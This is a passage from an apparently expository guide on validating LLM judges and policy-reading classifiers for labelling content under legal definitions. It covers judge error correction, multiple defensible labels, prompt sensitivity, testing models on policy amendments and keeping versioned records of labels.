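The models cleared nearly all the safe posts in the random set but flagged most of the safe posts in the set that Bluesky had already labelled, probably because a safe post with a Bluesky label is usually a near miss. If a team used Gemini 3.5's error rates on the labelled posts to correct the share of random posts that the model flagged, the corrected share would be around −200%.

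Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of violations changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an item is a violation. On Bluesky, the errors also depended on how borderline the item was. A team therefore needs a sample of difficult items to find faults in the rubric, and a separate random sample to measure the judge's error rates, drawn from the setting where the judge will be used.

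A team that compares how often two chatbots give diagnoses should have lawyers label a sample of answers from each, because the judge may grade one chatbot less reliably than the other. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge graded its answers much less reliably than Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both results with the same judge error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate, and the 95% interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when these figures are poor.

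### When more than one label is defensible

All these calculations assume that each item has one correct label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which raters could reasonably give more than one answer, which they call rating indeterminacy. For example, a lawyer could reasonably answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether "Your symptoms fit depression" is a diagnosis under the Illinois act. If two lawyers have to choose and both choose "no", their labels don't show that "yes" was also reasonable.

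Guerdan and colleagues used five models to judge whether online comments were toxic. The existing human labels combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so the researchers had to assume how many people who gave that answer would also have considered "toxic" a reasonable label. The table shows how often two of the models made the same decision to allow or suppress a comment as the human raters would have.

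| Would also have accepted "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranks first in every row on the usual measure, agreement with the raters' most common answer, because the recorded answers never change. At 30%, it performs 34% worse than Mistral Small. A later version of the study, with nine models and 11 rating tasks, reports losses of up to 31%. Newer models wouldn't solve the problem, since the information is missing from the human labels.

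When the law supports more than one label, lawyers can select every label they consider reasonable, or choose a third option that means both are defensible. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with this third option was as useful for choosing an LLM judge as three ratings without it. The team can then report the violation rate under each reading of the law.

Very high agreement with human labels can also be a warning sign on such items. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) found that four of 54 models agreed with human annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. The paper suggests this could mean either that the models are more reliable or that they oversimplify difficult cases.

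### Trained classifiers and models that read the policy

If the law changes, a team that uses a conventional classifier has to relabel the training examples and retrain it. Some newer models take the policy as input each time they label an item, so the team can edit the policy instead. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever policy a developer supplies, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). CoPE is a much smaller model of the same kind.

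Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on policies that contradict each other. The same post could violate one policy and be allowed under another, so CoPE couldn't succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. CoPE and GPT-4o read the policy, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma were trained on fixed categories. A dash marks a category the model wasn't trained on.

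| Content | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, team's own test | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech, public Ethos dataset | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | – | 52 |

CoPE's advantage is largest on the team's own tests, whose labels came from the same process as its training data. On Ethos, which other researchers created, all four models score within two points of each other. Reading the policy seems to help most when the policy is unusual, as legal definitions often are. For example, § 130 treats refugees as a protected group, but the EU text doesn't.

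The CoPE results may not extend to the hardest legal terms, because Chakrabarti and colleagues used only policies clear enough for people to apply almost identically. They also left out criteria that require readers to infer the author's intentions. This second restriction excludes "knowingly" in Nevada's law and much of the German definition of incitement.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 score of 82.9% for both models on a public moderation dataset. In an internal test with several policies at once, the larger model was right on 46.3% of items and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. An item counted as right only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy, so these figures understate accuracy on individual policies. With five policies and independent errors, for example,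 a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

A trained classifier is therefore worth considering for a stable definition with many labelled examples, but few legal definitions have that many examples. A model that reads the policy is more practical when the law is new, changes often or varies by state. The policy text should include the exceptions and detailed rules as well as the definition. When Majumdar and colleagues added such details to Bluesky's short descriptions, F1 scores rose by up to 25% and the models flagged about half as many posts.

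### What happens when the wording changes?

A model may keep applying the old rule after the team edits the text. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by removing only the rule that an item violated, which changed the correct label from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its answer in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply supplied policies, did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, even though the policy's meaning stayed the same. These are small models, and larger ones may do better, but a developer can't assume that a model built to read policies follows them closely.

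Models trained on fixed categories can be even harder to redirect. On Majumdar and colleagues' random posts, Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap.

Changes to the prompt can also affect a judge's error rates, even when the law stays the same. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B falsely flagged 97% of the harmless items in one benchmark. That rate fell to 49% when the researchers paraphrased the policy, and to 33% when they instead swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On another benchmark, the same swap raised Gemma 2 9B's miss rate from 6% to 46%. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on both the model and its exact prompt, so a team has to measure them again after any edit.

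A good test of whether a model follows an amendment uses items whose correct label the amendment changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image moderation, shows a model the same image under two policies and gives credit only if both answers are right. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice, so it gets half the labels right but none of the pairs. The sentence "This patient is within the approved population for drug X" could be tested the same way under the 2022 and 2026 versions of the FDA's guidance.

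If a model fails this test, its developers can train it on similar pairs. *SingGuard* (2026) creates them by editing rules, for example by adding an exemption or changing what the rule requires about intent, and then relabelling the content under the new text.

### Version records

Each stored label should include a record of the law and the rubric behind it. The same output about drug X could have these two records, if the program meets the other criteria:

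| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 520(o)(1)(E) | Section 520(o)(1)(E) |
| Official guidance | FDA, 2022 | FDA, 29 January 2026 |
| Rubric version | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Judge | Exact model version and prompt | Exact model version and prompt |
| Criterion 3 | Fails | Meets |
| Label | Device | Exempt |
| Reason for the new label | – | New FDA example |

The team should keep the first record, because it is still the right one for a study of how the FDA's 2022 guidance applied. Storing the answer to each question separately also makes updates easier. When the FDA moved urgency from criterion 3 to criterion 4, a team with such records could find and update only the affected items.

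The record should include the date of the conduct as well as the date of the label. Tennessee's law on advertising AI as a mental health professional took effect on 1 July 2026. An advertisement that ran only in June and an identical one that ran in July therefore need different labels under that law, even if an annotator reads both in December.

Nagl recommends that examiners who use an LLM judge stay on one version of it, keep a versioned rubric and apply any correction to every script. The same rules suit legal labels, because otherwise identical replies could get different labels depending on when the LLM read them. Some examination boards also hide scripts with known scores among the new ones to detect graders who have become stricter or more lenient. A team can do the same with items that lawyers have already labelled, especially after a company updates the model. When a statute, its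 guidance or a court's interpretation changes, the lawyers have to review their labels before the team can use them again.
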